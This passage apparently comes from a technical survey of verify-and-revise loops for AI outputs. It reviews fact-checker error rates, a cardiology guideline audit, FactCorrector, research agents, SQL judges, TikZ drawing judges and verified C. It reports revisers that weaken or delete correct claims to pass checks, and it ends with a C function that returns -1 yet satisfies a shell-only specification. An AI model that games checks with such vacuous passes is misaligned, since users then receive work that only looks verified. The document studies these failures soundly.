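One stopping rule for a refinement loop is to accept an answer with no contradicted claims, and a stricter one is to accept it only if every claim has support. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses the stricter rule, under which a single unfaithful claim condemns the whole answer. The table applies both rules to edited versions of the biography, with *K* = 10:

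| Version | Precision | F1@10 | No contradictions | Everything supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 70% | 70% | Fails | Fails |
| Birth year deleted | 78% | 74% | Passes | Fails (7 of 9) |
| Birth year corrected to 1901 | 80% | 80% | Passes | Fails (8 of 10) |
| Birth year, cornet and coin deleted | 100% | 82% | Passes | Passes |
| Only "he played the trumpet" | 100% | 18% | Passes | Passes |

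Deleting the birth year satisfies the first rule, even though the invented coin remains. The stricter rule removes the coin but also the true claim about the cornet. F1@10 penalizes the one-claim biography, but it ranks the version with three deletions above the one that corrects the error and keeps everything else.

Both rules give a definite yes or no, as a compiler does, but neither is an exact check, because the ten verdicts they rely on can be wrong. For example, if the evidence came from an old encyclopedia, the original biography would pass the first rule.

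The verdicts may not be repeatable. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran the same checker twice on 293 claims, with identical evidence and settings meant to remove randomness. The judge's verdict changed on 20 of them. Accuracy changed by only one claim on each of the three datasets, because the changed verdicts nearly cancelled out.

FActScore's automatic version can match human scores on average while misjudging many individual claims, as long as it rejects about as many true claims as it accepts false ones. A method can therefore be good for measuring models but poor at guiding revision. A reviser acts on each verdict separately, so it may delete a true claim in one paragraph and leave a false one in the next.

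### Where the errors come from

A text's factual precision score depends partly on how it is split into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer found that SAFE split a description of Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If a splitter did the same to one of Armstrong's supported claims, the biography's precision would rise from 70% to 77% (10 of 13) without any change to the text. Some statements lose their point when split. Song, Kim and Iyyer give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

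Adding context to a claim so that it makes sense alone can introduce something the answer never stated. *TriQua* (2026) tested whether extracted claims made sense alone and whether the original text implied them. VeriScore's claims did best on the first test but less well on the second. Splitting an answer into claims can also lose a qualifier. If an answer states that Armstrong was "probably" born in 1900 and the splitter drops "probably", the judge will check a stronger claim than the answer made.

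A claim's absence from a source is weak evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. For 13 of them, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For another seven, the page lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Three were annotator mistakes, and five were subjective statements that evidence couldn't have settled.

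The result can depend heavily on which source is used to check a claim. In one *LLMpedia* article about a research society's annual meeting, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six open. Other websites supported five of those six. Verdicts also go out of date as pages change and new evidence appears.

**Conflicting sources.** Min and colleagues assume in FActScore that the source never contradicts itself, but they found a case in which Wikipedia did. For one film, a table listed a single award for the producer, while the text listed several. Conflicts like the one over Armstrong's birth year are more common on the open web. Some benchmarks have a separate label for conflicting evidence, but checkers rarely assign it correctly. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested 11 methods on two such datasets. On this label, none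 scored above 0.22 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

A judge can have the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed the evidence at different points in unrelated text. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-70B was at least 83% accurate when the evidence came first, but only 64% accurate when it came about 70% of the way through an 8,000-token prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). The newer Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied much less.

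Safeguards can add errors too. Pavlíček and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the judge, then applied rules that replaced poorly justified verdicts with "not enough information". In their main set-up, 34 claims that were clearly true or false ended up with that label, although the judge had received all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge gave no definite verdict on 15, and the rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. For one claim about Labor Day, the judge's reasoning was that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". Because of this mismatch, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

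### What happens on obscure subjects

*LLMpedia* shows how these problems grow as a subject becomes more obscure. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles without looking anything up, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in its own text. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper, puts the public audit at 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, was the judge. These are the results against Wikipedia, for subjects that have a page there:

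| Links from the first article | Subjects with a page | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The true rate falls by 38 points, while the false rate stays below 2% after the first row, which covers only ten articles. Nearly all of the fall comes from claims the judge couldn't verify.

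The figures don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model makes no more false claims about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that the evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge. The evidence is unlikely to contradict an invented detail about a little-known person, so that detail will also count as unverifiable. Even if every verdict in the last row is right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. The companion paper is more careful, and describes the unverifiable claims as either obscure knowledge or plausible invention.

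The rare "false" verdicts are also the least reliable. A human annotator agreed with 81.8% of them in a sample of 33 checked against Wikipedia, and with seven out of ten checked against other websites. (The annotator's published totals contain only 24 false claims in the Wikipedia sample, which would put agreement at 73% at most.)

Feedback in a refinement loop is therefore least useful on obscure subjects, where correction is most needed. The checker will mostly find no evidence for or against a claim, which gives the reviser nothing to correct. Accepting every claim that isn't contradicted would let most of these claims through, while requiring support for every claim would delete many true ones.

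### How accurate checkers are with a supplied document

People use "fact-checking" to describe two tasks. The first is deciding whether a document supplied by the user supports a claim, which suits summaries and answers based on a company's own files. The second is deciding whether a claim is true, which also requires finding the evidence. If the supplied document wrongly says that Armstrong was born in 1900, a claim repeating that date can pass the first check and fail the second without either checker making a mistake.

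The main benchmark for checking claims against supplied documents is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts (the true-positive rate) and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (the true-negative rate). In November 2026 the best published average was 79.45%, from the model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, reported 79.51% for a system that combines three models, a negligible difference. They sell this system but have released its verdicts so that others can check the score.

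Hobbs and Hinson also give the two rates separately, for their system and for the models inside it:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| First commercial checker alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Second commercial checker alone | 88.4% | 66.3% |
| Frontier model alone (sample of 2,992 claims) | 79.7% | 79.5% |

The frontier model is stricter than the two commercial checkers, but it isn't clearly more accurate than the combined system. Results also vary widely between datasets. On summaries of news articles, GauntletScore accepted 95.0% of supported claims but caught only 57.9% of unsupported ones. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71.2% of supported claims and caught 92.7% of unsupported ones. On answers to questions written by experts, both rates were around 60%, not far above guessing.

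These rates are low for a refinement loop. In the notation used earlier, GauntletScore has a *d* of 0.772 and an *f* of 0.181. If 900 of 1,000 claims were supported, the checker would flag 77 of the 100 unsupported claims and 163 of the supported ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. With the repair and break rates from the earlier example (65% and 30%), the reviser would fix 50 claims and break 49.

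False alarms matter more when every claim must be supported, because a single one fails the whole answer. If errors were independent, the checker that accepts 81.9% of supported claims would pass an answer with ten such claims only 14% of the time (0.819 to the tenth power). The first commercial checker would pass it 32% of the time, but would also miss a third of the unsupported claims.

Some of the apparent errors are probably faults in the benchmarks. When Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent mistakes on other datasets, both models classed 38% as debatable or as errors in the official labels.

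### How accurate checkers are when they have to search

Accuracy usually drops when the checker has to find its own evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their checker small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when they switched to the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Letting the model plan further searches multiplied the cost but didn't recover the lost accuracy.

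Good results on one subject don't carry over reliably to another. Usmanova and colleagues tested Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest, on four datasets. It was right on 70.2% of biomedical claims but only 37.0% of social-media posts about climate change. On the climate posts, a simple statistical model given only the words of the claim, without any evidence, reached 60.2%.

Sanctuary had to run on limited hardware, so the researchers also tried a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples:

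| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Claims from the web (63) | Climate posts (55) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages from up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On the web claims, the model did well without evidence, but poor evidence cut its accuracy by more than half. This is probably because the model was asked how the claim related to the evidence, so it answered "not enough information" when the passages didn't address the claim, even if it knew the answer. The 81.0% may be inflated, since these claims come from published fact-checks that the model could have seen in training. The keyword search was also much cruder than a modern search engine, so the experiment doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would do with good search tools.

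## Rewriting answers from factual feedback

Verify-and-revise is the usual way to act on factual feedback. A checker judges the atomic claims in an answer, a reviser uses the evidence to rewrite only the contradicted ones, and the checker examines the new version. In the biography of Louis Armstrong, the reviser would change only the birth year, from 1900 to 1901.

Two early methods differ in where the evidence comes from. RARR searches for it and makes small edits to the draft. Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions about its draft and answer them separately. This reduces the influence of the draft's wording on the answers, but they still come from the model's memory. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes a comparison that shows why small edits matter. RARR and an older editor, EFEC, revised the same drafts using the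 same evidence. On answers to Natural Questions, EFEC produced a larger gain than RARR in how well the evidence supported the text (12.9 points versus 8.0), but it preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

Changing one claim may not be enough, because later claims can depend on it. If the biography also gives Armstrong's age when he joined King Oliver's band, a new birth year may make that age wrong. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced an error partway through an answer with the correct fact and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the error with a different wrong fact helped about as much, so most of the benefit can't have come from the correction being true. Verify-and-revise normally keeps the later text, so the checker has to flag each dependent error separately.

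### A loop checked by hand

Most evaluations of these loops treat the verifier's verdict on each claim as correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested that assumption by auditing the verdicts. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology published between 2021 and 2025. The guidelines suit this test because they contain many exact thresholds and graded recommendations. 100 of the questions each concerned a particular patient and 60 asked for facts, and a practising internist reviewed them all.

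The loop had five stages:

1. GPT-5.4 answered the question from memory in six or seven sentences, with an instruction not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims and set aside those about the individual patient.
3. A search found the five guideline passages most similar to each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and gave a one-sentence reason.
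5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the system split and checked the new answer again, for up to three rounds of correction.

In the last stage, the reviser received each refuted claim and the verifier's reason, but apparently not the guideline passage, so it had little chance of noticing if the verifier had misread the passage.

The researchers compared four ways of retrieving the evidence and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted 606 claims:

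| Retrieval set-up | Claims refuted | Real errors among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Small passages from the right guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |
| Total | 606 | 284 | 46.9% |

Searching only the right section helped a little. The researchers could identify that section because they had written each question from it, but most users couldn't say which section to search.

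The other 322 claims were not errors by the audit's standard. The verifier was wrong to flag 235 of them, which agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict them. The last 37 followed a different version of a guideline. A doctor would probably want to know about those, and counting them as errors would raise the share of useful flags to 53%.

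The internist confirmed the errors that the audit labelled as real, but apparently did not review the 235 claims it labelled as verifier errors. GPT-5.4, acting as a second verifier with the same passages, also refuted 113 of those 235 claims. Either the two models make similar mistakes or the audit was wrong about some of these claims.

The second verifier judged all 606 claims that the first had refuted and a sample of 300 that the first had accepted. The two agreed on 74.2% of these claims, a kappa of 0.505. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.) Almost all the disagreement was about claims the first verifier had refuted. The second accepted 289 of the 300 accepted claims but refuted only 383 of the 606 refuted ones. Acting only on the 383 claims that both refuted would have raised the share of real errors among the refuted claims from 47%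 to 61%, but it would also have meant ignoring 50 real errors.

### Errors found in one run and missed in the next

The 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims, because different runs or set-ups often flagged the same claim. Of these claims, 59 were real errors. Depending on the retrieval set-up, a single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the errors, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Most of the errors that a set-up caught were flagged in only one of its three runs.

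Masimov and colleagues recommend running the loop three times when catching errors matters, which costs less than two cents per checked answer. But extra runs add false alarms. With every run and set-up combined, only 59 of the 160 flagged claims (37%) were real errors. Requiring at least three of the four set-ups to flag a claim raised that share to 50.7%, but caught only 64.4% of the errors.

The recall figures may be too low, because GPT-5.4 seems to have written a new answer for each run, and some errors may have gone unflagged because they weren't in that run's answer. The figures may also be too high, because the 59 errors exclude any that the verifier missed in every run.

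### Repaired, weakened and broken claims

The researchers then followed each distinct claim to the end of the loop:

| Outcome | Real errors | Verifier errors | Correct by another source | Different guideline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
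| Still refuted at the limit | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The reviser repaired 64% of the real errors. But the verifier had also wrongly refuted 75 correct claims. When told to fix these, the reviser made 15 of them wrong and another 17 vaguer, and sometimes ignored the instruction. Overall, it broke about two correct claims for every five wrong ones it repaired.

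After the last round, the answers contained 76 refuted claims. The verifier was wrong about 27 of them. Of the 49 genuine errors, 17 (35%) came from the corrections, 26 were original errors that the loop had failed to fix, 3 were version mismatches and 3 were other new errors.

### Why convergence is not correctness

Between 85.2% and 95.1% of the loops converged, depending on the retrieval set-up, which means that the last check found nothing to refute. A converged answer may still contain an error, because the verifier's verdicts vary and an unchanged error may pass any new check.

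Revision can also converge by weakening a claim. For example, the reviser might change "Armstrong was born in 1900" to "Armstrong was born around the turn of the century". Evidence for 1901 no longer contradicts the claim, so it passes, but this is a partial vacuous pass because the reader still doesn't know the year. If the original claim was right, weakening it removes correct information without fixing an error.

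In the cardiology study, rewriting weakened 36 of the 160 distinct claims, and only eight of those 36 had been real errors. It most often weakened claims that were correct according to another source (11 of 18). Masimov and colleagues call this safe but note that the answers lose content. In medicine it may not always be safe. If a guideline recommends a treatment and the answer says only that doctors may consider it, a patient could miss out on that treatment.

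One way to guard against vague corrections is to grade them for specificity as well as truth. In grading examples from *Features as Rewards* (2026), a correction fails if it replaces a specific year with "the 1800s" or offers "various antiparasitic treatments" where the original named a drug. A correction that hedges but still names the drug pentamidine passes. Grading for specificity does not protect against a reviser that deletes the claim.

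### How the error rate fell to 1.7%

The main result of the cardiology study is that genuine errors remained in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. The number of claims with errors fell from 284 to 49, a drop of 83%. Masimov and colleagues describe a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 errors to 32, but this compares a count of claims with a count of answers. They don't report what share of answers were faulty at the start. For errors that the verifier flagged, the share was at most 14.8%, since 284 claims can be spread over at most 284 answers.

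That still looks too good for a verifier that misses more than half of the known errors in a single run. The final count includes only claims that the verifier still refuted, so errors it accepted from the start are in neither the 284 nor the 49.

In a separate test to estimate how many errors the verifier accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample contained extra claims that the second verifier had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7%), or about 452 of all 14,274 accepted claims (95 to 963).

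The verifier caught 284 of an estimated 736 initial errors, or 39%. If the revisions did not change the errors it missed, about 501 errors remained at the end. The loop would then have removed about a third of all errors, with a plausible range of 19 to 62%, and up to a quarter of the final answers would still have contained an error. Most of the remaining errors were probably small. For instance, one accepted claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, while the guideline gives 170.

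### FactCorrector and the loss of correct claims

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) revises answers to open-ended questions in a loop that searches Google, whereas the cardiology loop used a fixed set of documents. It records which passages support or contradict each claim and one another, then calculates the probability that each claim is true. The reviser receives the claims that are probably false, with the linked passages, and has to remove any claim that the evidence can't settle. The system keeps a revision only if it improves measured factual precision.

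The main test used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers in the dataset came from people, and a model wrote the other half to be deliberately false. The researchers also tried a reviser that saw no evidence and relied on its memory. These are the average levels of factual precision:

| Model | Original answers | Revised from memory | Revised by FactCorrector |
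|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 95% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 91% | 93% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 94% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 72% | 84% |

For three of the four models, the evidence made almost no difference, perhaps partly because some of the errors were easy to spot without it. For example, one answer said that Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name. Evidence helped much more on biographies, where a model is less likely to remember the details. Llama's precision rose from 65% to 76% when it revised from memory and to 91% with FactCorrector. On history questions, where answers were already 84 to 89% precise in three of the four sets of measurements, FactCorrector changed precision by at most three points.

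The same assessment system supplied the feedback and scored the result, so these gains face the objection that Kadam raised about security scanners. A small user study avoids this problem. People compared original and corrected answers for 30 questions, with an average of 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each:

| Incorrect claims | Share | Correct claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
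| Not corrected, or corrected wrongly | 26.4% | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

The study doesn't distinguish whether a claim was "not preserved" because the new answer dropped it or because the new answer made it false. Most of these claims were probably dropped, because the prompt told the reviser not to copy the original answer, and a model writing a new answer tends to leave things out. If these averages held for every claim, the reviser corrected about 46 claims and lost about 37. The losses would be tolerable if the missing claims were minor, but much worse if the new answers contradicted them.

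A further experiment tested conflicting evidence by giving the system 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. The system should have left every claim unchanged. According to a model acting as judge, the claim kept its meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral but only 60% with Llama. The reviser's prompt may be partly responsible, since it calls for an answer that reflects all the evidence. One of its worked examples gives the answer "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." With that approach, an answer about Armstrong would include two possible birth years even if the only page supporting 1900 came from an old encyclopedia.

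### News summaries

A more cautious loop avoids this damage but may correct very little. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested one on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a planted error such as a wrong name or date. For each claim, two models from different companies read Wikipedia, web search results and the start of the original article, then scored how strongly this evidence contradicted the claim. The system edited the claim only if the average score was above the midpoint.

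The system returned all 43 correct summaries unchanged. On the 57 faulty ones, a factuality score out of 100 rose only from 67 to 69, and the probability that the reference summary supports the revised one rose from 21% to 25%. The increase in probability would be consistent with the system correcting two or three summaries and leaving the rest unchanged. When Xie and Ni used Llama 3.3 70B instead to extract the claims and write the edits, the system made no edits.

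Human raters reported a larger benefit. They gave 50 of the summaries an average of 3.72 out of 5 for factual reliability before correction and 4.08 afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the edit counts, because correction must have left most of those summaries unchanged.

### Private document collections

Organisations that can't send confidential files to an outside company have to run smaller models on their own machines. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) presents a system for this setting that uses models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The system writes a report one section at a time and accepts each section if the documents support at least 80% of its claims. Otherwise, it searches for more evidence and revises the section, up to three times.

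Singh ran the system with and without the checking loop. The loop raised one automatic measure of agreement with the source documents from 73.3 to 76.7 on books, from 74.2 to 78.5 on financial reports and from 73.7 to 78.3 on court files. All three collections were public, so some of the books may have been in the models' training data.

These scores can't measure how much of the gain came from correction. When the evidence is insufficient, the prompt tells the reviser to "remove or weaken unsupported claims", and either action would also improve agreement with the source. Singh also found that, on court files, a checker with a stricter threshold of 90% rejected valid claims because their legal wording didn't appear in the retrieved passages. The extra revisions sometimes made the text less fluent.

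A text can also agree with its sources and still be poor. The published sample, a guide to financial independence based on a popular book, repeats the same advice in section after section. It also includes the instruction "to have a long memory of the document's comprehensive guide", which looks like it leaked from the system's own notes.

### Research agents that revise their reports

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, should be well placed to correct themselves because they can look for new evidence. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these agents on questions that experts had paired with lists of points a good report should cover. In one condition, they told the agent only to reflect on and revise its report. In another, they gave it feedback describing one point the report had missed.

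The table shows the change in the share of cited claims that their sources supported, and how many of the points already covered got worse:

| Agent | Change in supported citations after reflection | Points damaged by reflection | Requested points added | Points damaged while adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | −2 to −10 points | 14.9% | 93.6% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | −56 to −67 points | 20.5% | 92.6% | 34.3% |
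| LangChain Open Deep Research | −3 to −9 points | 8.5% | 93.0% | 38.6% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | Not measured | 9.9% | 90.2% | 31.5% |
| DR Tulu | −3 to −6 points | 11.4% | 90.3% | 23.5% |

The agents nearly always made the addition they were asked for, but they damaged about a quarter to two fifths of the points they had already covered. Reflection alone did less damage, but it lowered citation quality for every agent scored on it. Perplexity's citation quality dropped so much that broken or misplaced citations may explain the drop better than false statements. More detailed prompts and a separate revising agent did not solve the problem.

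These agents used models from 2025, and newer models may preserve much more of the text. The feedback also never identified a particular false claim, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well such agents repair errors. It does show that a model with access to search can still damage a long text when it rewrites the whole thing.

### What good evidence can fix

Factual refinement is most likely to succeed when the evidence is authoritative, complete and current. An authoritative source settles disagreements, so the reviser doesn't have to choose between two pages or include both answers. If the source is complete, a claim it doesn't mention is probably unfounded. If the source isn't current, an answer that follows it can be out of date, as in an example from Huang where a passage names the previous holder of an office.

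Reports about a system's own work can come close to meeting all three conditions. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a group of agents that check proofs in statistics papers using Lean. One agent writes a report on the results, and a second compares the draft with the record of the reviews and the compiler's notes. The second agent found problems in every first draft, including 17 to 25 in each report on three published papers. Many were small, such as wrong line numbers. In one case, the draft included advice to add an argument to a paper that no reviewer had asked for, and the system replaced the sentence with what the reviews had concluded. The checker could do this because the answer was in the record. The results don't show how many problems it missed.

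The cardiology guidelines also come close. They were authoritative and mostly recent, and the researchers had checked the tables by hand against the originals. Gaps in the documents and differences between versions accounted for 87 of the 606 flags (14%), while the verifier's mistakes accounted for 39%. Better documents would therefore have prevented fewer false alarms than more careful reading by the verifier.

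A simpler program could do some of that reading. Two thirds of the 59 real errors involved a wrong number or a recommendation of the wrong strength. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a checker for numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five errors the internist found among the accepted claims. Comparing 175 with 170 is an exact check, provided the search has found the right row of the right table.

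## Outputs that pass the check but may still be wrong

In many tasks a tool can check one part of an output exactly, while the rest depends on judgement:

| Output | What the tool settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | It runs and only reads data | Whether it answers the question |
| Drawing written as code | It produces an image | Whether the image shows the requested change |
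| C program with a specification | The program meets the specification | Whether the specification says what the user wanted |
| System model in SysML v2 | An engineering tool can load it | Whether it describes the intended system |

A loop can repeat until the output passes the tool's check. Checking what is in the last column requires a judge, usually another model. Without one, that column goes unchecked.

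### Database queries that run

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets road-safety staff question Wisconsin's database of 4.4 million crash records in plain English. A model turns each question into an SQL query. Ordinary code then checks that the query is valid SQL, only reads data and uses columns that exist, before the database runs it. The researchers tested nine small models on 300 questions for which analysts had prepared the right answers. With the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 297 queries ran, but 55 of them returned the wrong result.

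One question was how many pedestrian crashes occurred in each season in Milwaukee County in 2023. The query selected the right crashes but counted them by month, so it returned twelve numbers instead of four. When the model summarised these rows for the user, it also gave the total as 544 crashes instead of 535 and named February as the lowest month, although January was lower.

To catch such errors, the researchers had the same model judge each question, query and result. They tried three versions of the judge:

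| Judge | Wrong results accepted, of 55 | Correct results rejected, of 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 17 |
| With definitions from the data dictionary | 31 | 14 |
| With a checklist asking for evidence | 51 | 3 |

The original judge caught only 40% of the errors (*d* = 0.40) and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct results (*f* = 0.07). With the checklist, which was meant to make it more rigorous, the judge accepted nearly everything.

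The researchers then let the judge's criticisms drive revision, for up to three attempts per question:

| Set-up | Repairs | Regressions | Correct, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 80.7% |
| Simple rules about the result | 1 | 0 | 81.0% |
| Original judge | 2 | 2 | 80.7% |
| Original judge, rules and a vote among five queries | 6 | 23 | 75.0% |
| Judge with the data dictionary | 8 | 1 | 83.0% |
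| The same judge, with more evidence for the reviser | 10 | 1 | 83.7% |

In the set-up that turned 23 answers from right to wrong, the model wrote up to five queries and the system kept the result that most of them returned. The judge alone had caused two regressions and the rules none, so the vote probably caused most of the 23. A wrong result can win the vote when several queries share a mistake.

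The data dictionary helped with errors like confusing the columns BIKEFLAG and CYCLFLAG. BIKEFLAG marks crashes involving bicycles and CYCLFLAG marks those involving motorcycles, which is hard to guess from the names. With the dictionary, the judge flagged only 24 errors instead of 22, but repairs rose from two to eight. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from better advice about what to change.

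Zhu and colleagues designed the last two set-ups after studying failures on these same 300 questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. None of the set-ups with the dictionary corrected any errors on questions that compared two groups or periods. The model was weakest in this category, with 13 of 30 correct.

### Drawings that compile

TikZ is a language for drawing diagrams in code. If a user asks a model to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark, the model might delete the fins instead. The code would still compile, so only someone who looks at the picture would notice the mistake.

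In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) tested how well a revision loop can work when the check on the picture is unreliable. They used 100 editing tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 30B as revisers and judges. Each judge gave a score and written advice, and each attempt ended at the first perfect score or after five rounds of judging. Eight people also rated the drawings so the researchers could compare their ratings with the judges' scores.

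The judges' scores were too high. Human raters found faults in 24% of the edits that Gemini gave a perfect score when it judged its own edits from the images alone. They found faults in 72% of those that Qwen gave a perfect score when it judged its own edits from the images and the code.

The best judge had an F1 score of 0.815, which combines the share of accepted drawings that were right with the share of right drawings that were accepted. This is less impressive than it sounds, because another judge got its best score, 0.751, at a threshold of zero, which means accepting every drawing. Accepting everything scored this well because Gemini was a strong enough reviser that about 60% of its drawings were right.

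**Why false acceptance is so costly.** If the judge rejects a good drawing, the loop continues and may still end well. If it accepts a bad one, the loop ends and the user receives the bad drawing. Suppose the judge flags a share *d* of the wrong drawings in every round and the reviser repairs a share *r* of those. Ignoring any later regressions, the share of wrong drawings that the loop ever repairs is

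*dr* / (1 − *d*(1 − *r*))

With *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.4, the loop repairs at most 37.5% of wrong outputs, however many rounds the budget allows. The check accepts the other 62.5% while they are still wrong. With an exact check (*d* = 1) and the same reviser, the loop would eventually repair every wrong output.

**A good scorer may be a poor adviser.** To score a picture, a judge only has to detect that it doesn't match the instruction, but useful advice has to help the reviser find the fault in the code, which in TikZ may be a long list of curves and coordinates. Shown only the code for the shark, GPT-4 described it as an abstract landscape and Gemini 3 as a seagull. Feedback such as "The teeth are still there" may be accurate without helping the reviser work out which curves to delete.

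The researchers separated the two abilities with two artificial judges. One always replied that the edit had not been made, whatever the drawing looked like. The other gave no advice but scored each drawing by its similarity to versions that people had rated perfect. These are the approximate numbers of perfect edits out of 100:

| Signal | Qwen as reviser | Gemini as reviser |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 20–24 | 75 |
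| Always "not applied" | 28–30 | Below 75 |
| Gemini's score and advice | 33–36 | Slightly above 75 |
| Similarity score, no advice | 28–30 | Up to 85 |

Qwen needed advice to improve, while Gemini gained most from stopping revision at the right time, because most of its first attempts were already right and revising those could only make them worse. The similarity score requires correct drawings for comparison, which a user would not have, so the result of 85 shows what accurate stopping could achieve, not what a real judge achieves.

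Reux and colleagues also read 138 revision steps to see which advice worked. The advice that led to perfect edits located every fault, included how to fix it and kept to the original instruction. Some advice departed from the instruction and criticised other features of the drawing. In many steps the reviser only reformatted the code or added comments, without visibly changing the drawing. Judges that split the instruction into several properties or wrote programs to analyse the image did no better than a model that simply looked at it.

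### Programs that satisfy the prover

The risk of proving a program against too weak a specification is greater when the same model writes both, as it does in the system that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, describe. GPT-5.4 reads a request and writes a C function with a formal specification, and a tool called Frama-C tries to prove that the function meets it. If the proof fails, the model first revises only the specification and supporting annotations, for up to five attempts. After that it may revise the code as well. Once the proof succeeds, a separate checker compares the specification with the request:

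| Benchmark | Tasks | Proved | Proved, with an acceptable specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 95 | 73 |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 61 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 142 | 118 |

On HumanEval-X, the checker rejected 22 proved programs. Nine had what Wang, Sun and colleagues call shell-only specifications, which cover properties like memory safety and the range of the result but nothing specific to the task. The other 13 had specifications that contradicted the request or were too unclear to match with it.

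One of their examples asks for the first position at which a value `x` appears in a list, or −1 if it doesn't appear. A shell-only answer to that request could look like this:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0 && (n == 0 || \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1)));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures -1 <= \result < n;
*/
int find_first(const int *a, int n, int x) {
    return -1;
}
```

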